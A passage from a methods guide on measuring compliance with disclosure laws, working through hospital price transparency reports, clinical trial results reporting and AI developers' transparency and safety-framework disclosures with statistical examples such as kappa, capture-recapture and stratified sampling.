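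Some of these objections may not affect the compliance rate, because the grounds for failing a hospital listed in the group's July 2023 report do not include a file's location, format or size. Blanks and formulas did count against hospitals. A blank may mean that the hospital left out a price or that no such price exists, for instance because the insurer pays one sum for a whole operation instead of paying for each item separately, so blanks are another case of null compliance. The group did have some evidence of omissions, because hospitals often listed far more accepted insurance plans elsewhere on their websites than in their price files.

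Cleverley + Associates' *Patient Rights Advocate Dramatically Overstates Hospital Non-compliance*, an article by a consultancy that advises hospitals, adds that some hospitals have no cash prices to post, and that an insurer may appear only once in a file because the hospital has only one contract with it. It also points out that Patient Rights Advocate never defined a "sufficient" number of prices. This last objection is the most serious for measurement, because without a stated cut-off nobody can repeat the marking or work out how many hospitals would pass under a different one.

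The group replied that other reviews may check only that a file exists, and it quoted CMS's admission that its own review "does not include all the requirements" of the regulation. CMS decides which hospitals to penalise, and the association calls it "the only true arbiter" of compliance, but its check is still partial. *Health Care Transparency* (2024), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that CMS needed more information on whether hospitals' price data were complete and accurate. The 70% figure probably overstates full compliance, because leaving out requirements can only raise the pass rate. The 24.5% figure is probably too low, because the group failed hospitals for some blanks and formulas that the rule allows.

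### What all-or-nothing marking does to a rate

Both headline figures count only hospitals that met every criterion, but CMS reported on two criteria and the group applied many more. The number matters because small failure rates multiply. Suppose a rule has ten independent requirements and 95% of hospitals meet each one. The share that meets all ten is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Only 60% of hospitals fully comply, although the average hospital meets 95% of the requirements. If 87% of hospitals met each requirement, 76% would pass a check with two requirements and 25% would pass a check with ten. These results are close to the two published figures, so a figure near 70% and one near 25% can describe the same hospitals. The group's tests were not equally hard, however, and its result depended heavily on two of them. In the 24.5% report, 49% of hospitals failed the test on naming insurers and plans,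 and 46% failed the test on sufficient prices.

This result depends on the assumption that compliance with each requirement is independent of compliance with the others. Full compliance would be 95% if the same 5% of hospitals failed all ten requirements, and 50% if no hospital failed more than one. Compliance with the two CMS criteria was almost independent, since 82% of hospitals met each one and 70% met both, compared with the 67% expected under independence.

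An assessor's mistakes compound in the same way. An assessor who wrongly marks 2% of met requirements as unmet will fail 18% of fully compliant hospitals on a ten-item checklist.

All-or-nothing marking fits the legal question, since an organisation that breaks one requirement has broken the rule, but it treats a missing column the same as a missing file. An assessor can show the difference by publishing the pass rate for each item alongside the share of organisations that passed them all. In the report that found 24.5% of hospitals compliant, for example, another 5.8% had no usable price file, and the remaining 70% had posted something that failed at least one test.

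### Comparing one year with the next

PatientRightsAdvocate.org has published eight reports on the rule.

| Report | Hospitals reviewed | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 500 | 5.6% |
| February 2022 | 1,000 | 14.3% |
| August 2022 | 2,000 | 16.0% |
| February 2023 | 2,000 | 24.5% |
| July 2023 | 2,000 | 36.0% |
| February 2024 | 2,000 | 34.5% |
| Late 2024 | 2,000 | 21.1% |
| September 2026 | 2,000 | 49.4% |

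The fall in late 2024 followed revised CMS requirements for price files, which took effect that July. In *Just 21% of U.S. hospitals complying with federal price transparency rule*, the group failed hospitals whose files did not pass the CMS validator or follow its naming format, or that lacked a required text file. Its July 2023 method had listed none of these grounds. The group accused hospitals of rolling back their transparency, and reported that 449 hospitals it had passed in February, about two-thirds of all those it passed that month, now failed. Some may have removed prices, but a different test would produce a drop like this even if no hospital had changed its file.

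The results for individual chains also suggest that the test had changed. In July 2023 the group passed 98% of the hospitals it reviewed at Kaiser Permanente and none of the 179 at HCA Healthcare. In late 2024 it passed none of Kaiser's and 56% of HCA's. Large chains tend to produce their price files centrally, so one head office's decisions can change the national figure. HCA's 179 hospitals made up 9% of the sample.

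The revised rule also gave hospitals more freedom to leave out dollar amounts, so the group began to score prices separately from compliance. In late 2024, 16.8% of hospitals posted enough dollar prices to pass the group's price test, and 6.7% passed that test and were also scored as compliant. None of HCA's hospitals passed the price test.

The *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026) put compliance at 49.4%, the highest in the series. In *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, the group credits most of the rise to better technical guidance from CMS, which helped hospitals meet the file format and access requirements. Only 18% of hospitals posted dollar prices for at least half of their items and services. If that test is comparable with the 2024 one, the compliance rate more than doubled while the availability of actual prices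 hardly changed.

When a rule changes, the rubric has to change with it. An assessor can still compare scores from before and after the change by marking one year's files under both the old and new rubrics, which requires keeping copies of the files.

### Checking that assessors agree

A rubric is of little use if two people get different answers from it. The simplest test is to have two assessors mark the same disclosures separately and count how often they agree, but this count flatters them when most of the answers are the same. In this invented example, two assessors each mark 100 disclosures on one question:

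| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: not met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 disclosures out of 100. But each of them answers "met" 90% of the time. If they handed out answers at random at that rate, they would both answer "met" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both answer "not met" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

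κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The table shows why 90% agreement gives only a middling kappa. At least one assessor found a failure in 15 disclosures, and they agreed on only five of those. Compliance research is largely a search for failures, so this disagreement matters more than their agreement on the 85 easy cases where neither found one.

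For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, two team members independently answered each of 100 questions about 13 companies and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers. Raw agreement was almost the same as in the invented example, but companies earned only about 31% of the points at that stage. If both assessors gave points at that rate, chance agreement would be about 57% and kappa about 0.75, much higher than in the invented example.

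Assessors can agree and still be wrong. For its July 2023 report, PatientRightsAdvocate.org had a separate data company, FireLight Health, validate a large sample of the data. A check like this can catch marks that don't follow the rubric, but the hospitals complained that the rubric itself didn't match the rule. To address this, a lawyer needs to compare each question with the legal text before marking starts.

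### How researchers score AI developers

Researchers began scoring AI developers' disclosures before any law required them. The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, has 100 one-point questions about how a company builds, tests and distributes its main model. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

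Seven companies answered the questions in their own reports. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. All 13 companies could then respond to their provisional scores, and the average rose by 9.7 points. In the final scores, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25.

Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies writing their own reports can reveal information that outsiders could not find. Much of the evidence supports this. On 59% of the questions about training data, computing power and other inputs, only company-written reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the questions about the model itself and 22% of those about its use after release. Companies are least likely to have already published details of their inputs, so their own answers should help most there.

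But companies that decline to write a report may also be less open in general. To test this, the team looked at six questions about things anyone could find if they existed, such as downloadable model weights or published terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to these, yet the companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. Every company earned the points for terms of use and for a log of changes. On the other four questions the averages were 65% and 38%, a gap nearly as wide as the one in the overall scores. Four questions and 13 companies are thin evidence, but differences in general openness probably explain a good part of the overall gap. Anthropic, which did not write a report but did discuss its provisional scores at length, scored 46, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta, which all wrote reports.

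An audit of a legal duty should score a company on what it had published by the deadline, before anyone asked, and give no credit for helping the assessor.

The index is as hard to compare over time as the hospital series. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but both the companies and the questions had changed. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several stricter. Individual answers are better evidence that companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

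In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, documents that SB 53 now makes compulsory for large developers. They marked each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 51%. The team published the score, its reasoning and any supporting quotation for each of the 780 marks, so a company can contest a particular mark instead of the whole ranking.

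These scores measure what companies promised in writing. The study does not test whether companies kept those promises, and it found that many were too vague for anyone to tell. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework, so a framework with a very low score could be the easiest to comply with because it promises so little.

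### Marking with language models

Because reading hundreds of long documents is slow, researchers have begun to use language models to search and assess them. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation and gives what it finds to three language models. Each one labels a topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. Assessing 50 AI models this way cost less than $3.

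The low cost would let an assessor check every new document the day it appears. The system's accuracy is harder to establish. A majority vote removes random errors but not errors that all three models share. Mamirov and colleagues validated the system by running it on several kinds of AI model, which shows that it can handle different formats but not that its marks match a careful human's.

Two other teams did compare people with software. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues had both human researchers and an AI agent search for information. On an average of eight questions per company, the agent missed information that people had found, and on 13 it found information that they had missed. It did best when facts were scattered across many web pages, and worst when the task required reading a few technical documents closely. The human researchers'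 errors were mostly omissions, but the agent also submitted material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to notice. Dalerci and colleagues had two people score each model, then compared the results with an AI agent's. The human and AI results differed in 27.4% of cases, and a team member reviewed each of these.

The index team used Claude 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. An assessor can check this by marking a random sample of documents by hand and calculating kappa between those marks and the model's. It is sensible to have the software search widely and propose marks with quotations, and to have a person confirm every failure before publishing it, because a false accusation of breaking the law does more harm than a missed point in a ranking.

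### Why a transparency score is not a compliance rate

Mamirov and colleagues describe their results as compliance and report about 80% for xAI. The Stanford index gave xAI 14 out of 100. Neither figure is the share of its legal duties that xAI has met. The two teams looked at different models and used different methods, and their rubrics also give points for different things. The *Atlas* gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. The index has 34 questions on data, computing power and other inputs, on which xAI earned at most three points.

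Averages also let a company make up for a missing item with a good answer elsewhere, which a statute doesn't allow. A developer that publishes excellent information about energy use but no safety framework could rank well and still violate SB 53.

A ranking may include companies that the law does not cover. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, and IBM has described its Granite 3 model as having 8 billion parameters. By the approximation in the previous section, a model of that size would need about 2,000 trillion tokens of training data to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Granite 3 almost certainly falls short, so IBM would not have to publish a transparency report for a model of that size.

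The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models shows how much a score can differ from compliance. Wan and colleagues found that the eight companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than the five that had not, a difference they describe as slight. The gap depends heavily on single companies, shrinking to about 4 points without IBM, which signed, and growing to 19 without AI21 Labs, which did not. The researchers think the code did not cause the gap, because it took effect in August 2025, when they were already scoring the reports. Dalerci and colleagues' rubric gives points for signing the code, so anyone using the rubric to test whether signatories document their models better would first have to remove that question.

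Even a later edition of the index could miss much of the code's effect. The code's documentation form covers information that the EU's AI Office can request, but the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. A company could therefore keep every commitment it made by signing and gain almost no points in an index that counts only public information.

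## Finding documents that were never published or came late

A researcher can record on a checklist that a document exists once they find a copy, but showing that it doesn't exist takes more work, because an unsuccessful search may mean only that they looked in the wrong place. In the New York hiring-software study, 26 employers answered a follow-up email, and two of them sent audit reports that the search had missed.

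### Establishing an absence

Researchers should write the search protocol before looking at any organisation, so that widely suspected organisations get the same search as the rest. It should specify which pages to open, which terms to search for on the organisation's site and in a general search engine, how long to spend, and what counts as finding the document. Researchers should log out of any accounts before searching, because the document has to be open to the public.

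Two people then follow the protocol without seeing each other's results. They save a copy of every page they open, with the date and time, including pages where the document should be but isn't. If an AI developer's model page has no link to a safety report on release day, a saved copy is much better evidence than a searcher's note that the link was missing, because the company could add it the next morning. Saving the page to a public web archive also helps, because then neither the researcher nor the company can alter the copy.

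If both searchers find nothing, the researcher writes to the organisation before counting the document as missing. The letter should ask where the document is and when it first went online, and give a deadline for replying. Researchers without official powers will get far fewer replies than government auditors, who can expect answers. For *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* (2024), the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked 100 hospitals, discussed the results with them, and heard back from 99.

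The letter matters because accusations are often wrong, or out of date by the time anyone checks them. From 2021 to 2023, CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals, most of which the public had reported for breaking the price rule, and found 26% compliant. Some of these may have complied all along, and others may have fixed their websites before CMS looked, but only dated copies of the pages could show which.

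A letter can also prompt the organisation to publish. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, describes a randomised study in the medical journal BMJ in which researchers who received an email reminder were more likely to post their trial results. Before sending the letter, the researcher should therefore record which documents are missing, and later report as late any that appear after it was sent.

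### Estimating what both searchers missed

Having two searchers also makes it possible to estimate how many documents neither of them found. The method, called capture and recapture, comes from wildlife biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose one searcher finds 12 documents, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same:

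total ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

The first searcher found 12 documents, including 8 of the second searcher's 10, which suggests that the first searcher finds about 80% of what exists. If 12 documents are 80% of the total, the total is 15. The two searchers found 14 different documents between them, so they probably missed about one. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 7 instead of 8 would have raised the estimated total to about 17.

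The calculation assumes that every document is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose 20 documents exist. Ten are linked from home pages, and each searcher has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other ten are deep in websites, and each searcher has a 20% chance of finding any one of those. On average, each searcher finds 11 documents, and 8.5 of these are found by both, so the estimate is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14. The estimate is too low because the easy documents account for nearly all of the overlap, which makes both searchers look more thorough than they are.

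Documents that neither searcher could have found don't affect the estimate. If a company puts its report on a page that nothing links to, the report adds nothing to either searcher's count or to the overlap, so the estimate would stay at 15 whether there were five such reports or fifty.

The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if the searchers divide the websites between them or count documents that are not what the law requires. If careful searchers follow the same protocol, though, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. Replies to the letters provide a check that does not depend on searching. If companies send several documents when the estimate was one, the documents are harder to find than assumed.

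### The inspector general's hospital audit

When a law covers thousands of organisations, researchers can check a random sample thoroughly instead of checking all of them badly. HHS OIG began with a list of 5,879 hospitals that had to follow the price rule and had billed Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) for inpatient stays between January 2021 and June 2022. It put the 375 hospitals owned by the three largest hospital systems in their own group, or stratum, because PatientRightsAdvocate.org had reported low compliance there, and put the remaining 5,504 in a second stratum.

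The auditors drew 30 hospitals at random from the first group and 70 from the second. Between 17 January and 14 March 2023, they downloaded each hospital's price information and tested it against 11 requirements for the machine-readable file and 18 for the consumer price list or estimator. Of the 100 hospitals, 37 failed at least one requirement, but the audit estimated that 46% of hospitals nationwide did not comply.

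The two percentages differ because the sample did not have the same mix of hospitals as the country. The three large systems supplied 30% of the sample but own only 6% of the hospitals, and their hospitals did much better than the rest. To correct for this, the auditors applied each group's failure rate to the number of hospitals in that group:

| | Hospitals in the country | Checked | Failed | Failure rate | Estimated failures in the country |
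|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest systems | 375 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 38 |
| All others | 5,504 | 70 | 34 | 49% | 2,673 |
| Total | 5,879 | 100 | 37 | 46% | 2,711 |

Each hospital checked in the first group represents 12.5 hospitals, and each one in the second represents about 79. The audit's summary gives only the total of 37 failures, but a reader could have worked out that three were in the first group and 34 in the second, because only that split gives 46%. Two and 35 would give 47%, and four and 33 would give 45%.

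A different random draw would have given a somewhat different answer. For each group, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is:

*N* × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of hospitals in the group, *n* the number checked and *p* the share that failed. The result is about 329 hospitals for the large group and 20 for the small one, which combine as √(329² + 20²) to give 330. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives a margin of 542 hospitals for a 90% confidence interval. The estimate runs from 2,169 to 3,253 noncompliant hospitals, or 37% to 55%, which matches the interval that HHS OIG published. Nearly all of the margin comes from the large group, where 70 hospitals were checked, and halving it would require checking roughly four times as many.

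In other words, between 45% and 63% of hospitals complied. That range excludes both the 24.5% that PatientRightsAdvocate.org reported in February 2023 and the 70% that CMS reported for late 2022, so sampling chance probably doesn't explain either gap. The reviews used different rubrics and covered different hospitals. CMS sampled only general acute care hospitals with more than 30 beds, while the auditors' list had no minimum size, and small hospitals told the auditors that they lacked the resources to comply.

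CMS argued that the audit gave hospitals in health systems a weight of 30% and all others 70%, when about 70% of American hospitals belong to a system. But those percentages are the two groups' shares of the sample. In the estimate, the three systems had a weight of 6%. Hospitals in smaller systems were in the second group, and a random draw would include them roughly in proportion to their numbers. CMS's suggestion of a separate analysis by hospital size was stronger. With only 70 hospitals, the draw could by chance have included too many small ones, and weighting by size would correct for that.

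Only five of the 37 failures were hospitals with no machine-readable file, all of them outside the three large systems. Weighted, these five represent about 390 hospitals, or 7% of the national total. This closely matches CMS's finding in October 2022 that 93% of hospitals posted a file, although five cases are too few for a precise estimate. (CMS also found that 81% met all its requirements for posting the file, which is probably the measure behind the 82% that the American Hospital Association quotes.) Out-of-date files were more common than missing ones, with another 16 of the 70 hospitals failing the requirement to update their file every year.

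### Clinical trials and the register

In medical research, outsiders can largely work out from a public register which trial results are due. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, within one year of the primary completion date. That is the date of the last participant's final visit for the trial's main outcome. A regulation that took effect in 2017 defined the trials covered in terms of specific entries on the register, so a computer program can apply most of the legal test.

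DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, wrote a program to find missing and late trial results and ran it on the whole register as it stood on 16 September 2019.

| Step | Trials |
|---|---|
| On the register | 316,342 |
| Not covered by the law | −294,817 |
| Covered, but not yet due | −16,650 |
| Due, but holding an official certificate of delay | −666 |
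| Results due | 4,209 |

Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (41%), late for 964 (23%), and not at all for 1,523 (36%).

The team resolved doubts in the sponsors' favour. It left out trials when missing or inconsistent entries made it unclear whether results were due, and if a completion date lacked a day, it assumed the latest possible day. The register keeps one relevant entry confidential for commercial reasons, so the team excluded trials whose status depended on it. These choices make each listed breach more certain, but the overall rate may still be wrong, because sponsors that leave gaps in their entries may also be worse at reporting results.

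The trial reporting law prevents much of the null compliance found in New York. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so DeVito and colleagues argue that a trial whose results look overdue because of a wrong date is still in breach. Two earlier studies didn't have the 2017 definitions, so they counted some trials that the law did not cover. One found that only 13% of trials reported results within a year.

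The team also built a public tracker, which the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford now runs. According to the institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the software allows 30 days after a deadline before marking a trial overdue, and treats every certificate of delay as lasting the maximum of two years. It doesn't count results published only in a journal, because the law requires them on the register. The tracker's front page, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, shows that its data were last updated on 3 November 2026.

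The newest official figure comes from a 2026 news release by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law. It reported that 29.6% of trials "highly likely" to be covered and past their deadline had no results on the register. On 30 March, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, compares the FDA's 29.6% with the 21.5% on a widely used independent tracker.

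The reason for the gap is unclear. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA did not disclose what period its analysis covered. If the independent tracker is the Bennett Institute's, its grace period and generous treatment of delay certificates would account for some of the difference. The FDA's own figure is only an estimate because, according to TranspariMED, the agency must go through each trial's files to be sure that the law applies. Formal findings against particular sponsors are therefore rare. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent ones went to two companies in October. A researcher who counted only official findings would miss nearly all the overdue trials.

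### Measuring how late a document is

The share of trials without results fell from 36% in 2019 to between 21.5% and 29.6% in 2026, but sponsors may not be reporting any sooner. A sponsor whose trial was a month overdue in 2019 has since had seven more years to report. Any measure of whether a document has ever appeared tends to improve as documents age, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Comparing documents at the same age avoids this. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Results had appeared for 58% within two years and for 81% within five. A study that stopped at two years would have counted 42% of the trials as unpublished, although more than half of those had results within five years. It also matters where results appear, because these figures include journal articles and conference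 papers. Only 46% of the trials had summary results on the register, which is where the law requires them when it applies.

An average delay can understate how late a group's disclosures are, because it includes only results that have appeared. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit. That average would leave out any studies whose results were never posted, so the group's full record may be worse.

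The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, keeps unpublished documents in the calculation for as long as anyone has watched them. At each point when a document appears, it compares the number that appeared with the number still outstanding and under observation. Suppose a researcher follows ten AI models, each of which needs a safety report. Six reports appear on release day, which leaves 4/10 outstanding. One of the remaining four models was released only five days before the study ends, so the researcher cannot say what happened to it after that. On day ten, one of the other three reports appears. The share still outstanding is then:

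(4/10) × (2/3) ≈ 0.27

An estimated 73% of reports are published by day ten. Counting the recent model as a failure would give 70% (7/10), and ignoring it would give 78% (7/9). The method assumes that recent releases will turn out like earlier ones, which is doubtful if a company has just changed its practice.

DeVito and colleagues used this method and found that half of the due trials had submitted results by day 424, 59 days after the deadline. They counted the date the sponsor submitted the results, not the date they became public, because the register's staff check submissions before posting them and the sponsor shouldn't be blamed for that delay. The curves also showed a pattern that a single rate would hide. Companies were more likely than other sponsors to report on time, with submissions rising sharply as the deadline approached, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay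 unreported.

### A log of AI model releases

No register lists the AI models that need a transparency report, so researchers have to build their own. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish the report by the time it deploys the model. The law has no one-year grace period like the one for clinical trials, so a report published the day after deployment is late. The register therefore needs to include both the time each model became available and the time its report appeared.

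A model's release date can be hard to determine. Wan and colleagues describe models that go through internal use, outside testing, experiments on some users, and launches in particular products or countries before they are generally available. Because SB 53 does not count access given mainly for testing, researchers should probably treat a model as released when the first ordinary customers can use it, even if the company announces the launch weeks later. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the transparency report must state a release date. Researchers should record that date but check it against other evidence, such as customers' posts or the developer's price list.

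For the second time, the date printed on a document is weak evidence, since the company can write whatever date it likes. Saved copies of the page are better. They place the report's first appearance between the last copy without it and the first copy with it. This invented log shows how much depends on the gap between copies:

| Model | Available to customers | Last saved page without report | First saved page with report | Finding |
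|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March, 10:00 | 3 March, 09:50 | 3 March, 10:00 | On time |
| B | 14 May | 21 May | 22 May | Seven or eight days late |
| C | 2 June | 1 June | 9 June | Anything from a day early to a week late |
| D | 20 June | 30 June | None | Missing after ten days |

Public web archives save many pages at irregular intervals, so researchers who rely on them alone will end up with many rows like Model C. They can avoid this by automatically saving developers' model and safety pages at least once a day, and more often around a launch, but they can't do this retrospectively.

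Commercial change trackers already do some of this monitoring. ConductAtlas (2026) stores copies of OpenAI's web page about its Frontier Governance Framework, each with a timestamp and a hash that changes if any character on the page changes. It detected a new version on 4 September 2026, but the only real difference was in the links to related articles, and the tracker rated the change as low in severity. Because a changed hash doesn't establish that the company has revised its policy, a person has to check what changed. A tracker can also miss a revision, because the framework is a separate document linked from the page, and a company could replace it without altering the page. The researcher therefore needs to save and hash both.

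Some cases will be disputed because nobody outside the company can tell whether a report was due. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its own framework to evaluate updates that bring "a material increase in performance". Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and reported the response in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations.

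Google's promise differs from the legal test, but developers could make the same argument about SB 53's phrase "substantially modified". The researcher should mark such releases as arguable in the log and calculate the rate with and without them. If 18 of 20 clear cases have a report on time and none of four arguable ones does, the rate is 90% without the arguable cases and 75% with them.

### Counting releases and counting companies

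SB 53 probably covers fewer than a dozen developers, so a researcher can check all of them. Doing so eliminates sampling error, the main source of uncertainty in the hospital audit, because the term (1 − *n*/*N*) in the standard error formula is zero when the number checked, *n*, equals the total, *N*. If seven of nine developers published on time, the rate for that period is 78%, and a confidence interval for sampling error would be meaningless.

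The remaining errors come from mistakes about which companies are covered, documents the searchers missed, and uncertain dates. With only nine companies, one wrong entry moves the rate by 11 percentage points. Listing the doubtful cases, with the rate under each reading, is more informative than a statistical margin of error.

Even a full count of past releases is only limited evidence of what developers will do next year. Ten releases from one company are also weaker evidence than ten from different companies, because the same staff and procedures probably produced all ten of that company's reports.

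For transparency reports the researcher should count releases, because the duty arises each time a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. Counting companies forces a choice about those with mixed records, as in this invented example:

| Developer | Releases | Reports on time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

The compliance rate by company is 33% if compliance means a perfect record, which one of the three developers has, and 67% if it means publishing at least one report on time, which two have done. The rate by release is 81%, or 13 out of 16. This rate can also mislead, because Developer A's many releases hide the fact that Developer C published no reports on time, so the researcher should publish each company's figures next to the total.

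In practice, a company may publish the EU-required training data summary for one model but not another. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. A count by company could have recorded OpenAI as having published.

For safety frameworks, the researcher counts companies instead, because each large developer must have one framework that covers all its frontier models. The researcher then logs every new version of each framework. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification for the change. An outsider can see whether a new version came with a justification, but cannot tell whether the company met the 30-day limit unless the document says when it adopted the change internally.

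## Measuring whether a published document can be found and used

A document can go online before its deadline and still be useless to the people the law is supposed to help. A patient who wants to compare hospital prices must find the price list, open and read it, and work out what a scan would cost. If any of these steps fails, the patient can't compare prices, so researchers should measure each one separately.

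### Finding the document

The easiest measure is the number of clicks needed to reach the document, but it depends on where the count starts. McGinty, Mathews and Evans (2021), in *Hospitals Hide Pricing Data From Search Results*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the price lists of UPMC, a Pittsburgh-based system of 40 hospitals, could be seven clicks from its main website, through links with labels such as "Patients & Visitors". The article also reported UPMC's reply that the lists were only about three clicks from each hospital's own pages. Both counts can be right, so a study should use the same kind of starting point for every organisation, such as the home page that a search engine lists first.

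The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman told the reporters that the number of clicks or scrolls is a good predictor of how many people will succeed. If users have a 90% chance of choosing the right link on each page, 73% of them (0.9^3) get through three pages without a mistake, and 48% (0.9^7) get through seven. People can go back and try again, so more of them would eventually succeed, but it would take them longer.

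To measure how long a document takes to find, the researcher asks test users to look for it within a time limit. Suppose ten people have ten minutes each. Six find the document, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, and four run out of time. The median for all ten is seven minutes, and the failure rate is 40%. The average for the six who succeeded is only 4.3 minutes, which makes the document look easier to find than it is. Ten testers are enough to reveal an obstacle but too few to rank organisations, because six successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even trained searchers sometimes fail, as the students in the New York hiring study did.

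Many people start with a search engine, so the researcher should also search with the words a member of the public would use and record whether the document appears on the first page of results. If it doesn't, the page's code may contain a "noindex" tag, which instructs search engines to leave the page out of their results. The server can also send this instruction separately, so checking only the code will miss some cases.

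An unhelpful title can also make a document hard to identify. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. They checked search engines, AI search tools and the places where developers usually keep documentation. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, they found a file called "Data Summary" that resembled the official template but did not mention the law, and they could not tell whether Microsoft meant it to comply.

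### Opening and reading it

A file meant for software needs a different test from a document meant for people. For a hospital's price file, the researcher checks whether a program can download it without human help and whether each column contains what its heading describes. The CMS validator does some of this checking. Web pages can also be hard to save, and Blankvoort and colleagues struggled to save a copy of one developer's summary because the page was so interactive.

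For prose, researchers often use a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level formula measures only the length of sentences and words. "We use many kinds of data" scores 2.5. "The text came from Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub" scores 7.6, about five school grades harder, even though only this sentence names any sources. (Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages.) A developer could therefore improve its score by deleting facts from its summary. The formula can flag a consumer notice that is written like a contract, but a good score is not evidence that a document is useful.

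### Completing a task

The most direct test is to give people a task that the law should make possible and see whether they can do it. For example, a tester might try to find what a particular insurer pays a hospital for a knee scan. The researcher should count wrong answers separately from failures to find an answer, because a patient with the wrong price may be worse off than one with none.

The result depends on who the testers are. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that complete details of how developers gather and process data would overwhelm ordinary consumers, and that disclosure laws should serve intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits. A price file of several gigabytes could be unusable for every patient and still be ideal for a company that builds price comparison tools. If a law is meant to help both consumers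 and intermediaries, the researcher should test both groups and report the results separately.

### Hospitals that blocked search engines

Less than three months after the hospital price rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal found that many hospitals had kept their price pages out of search results. Its reporters obtained the addresses of 3,190 disclosure pages from Turquoise Health and wrote a program to check each page's code for a tag that blocks search engines. They found the tag on 164 pages, about 5% of the total. Those pages held the price files of 307 hospitals, because some pages covered several hospitals in one system.

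Visitors could still reach many of the files through links on the hospitals' websites. "It's technically there, but good luck finding it," said Chirag Shah, who studies how people use computers. He considered the tag a clear sign of intent. Other computer scientists said the tag can be innocent, because web developers add it to unfinished pages to keep search engines from storing incomplete copies, and normally remove it when the page is ready. Some hospital owners said they had only recently finished their price pages.

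The hospital systems gave different explanations:

| Explanation | Hospital systems | Removed after the Journal's enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Old code, or a mistake | HCA, Avera, Ballad, Beaumont, Northern Light, UPMC | Yes |
| A website vendor added it, for unclear reasons | Gundersen | Yes |
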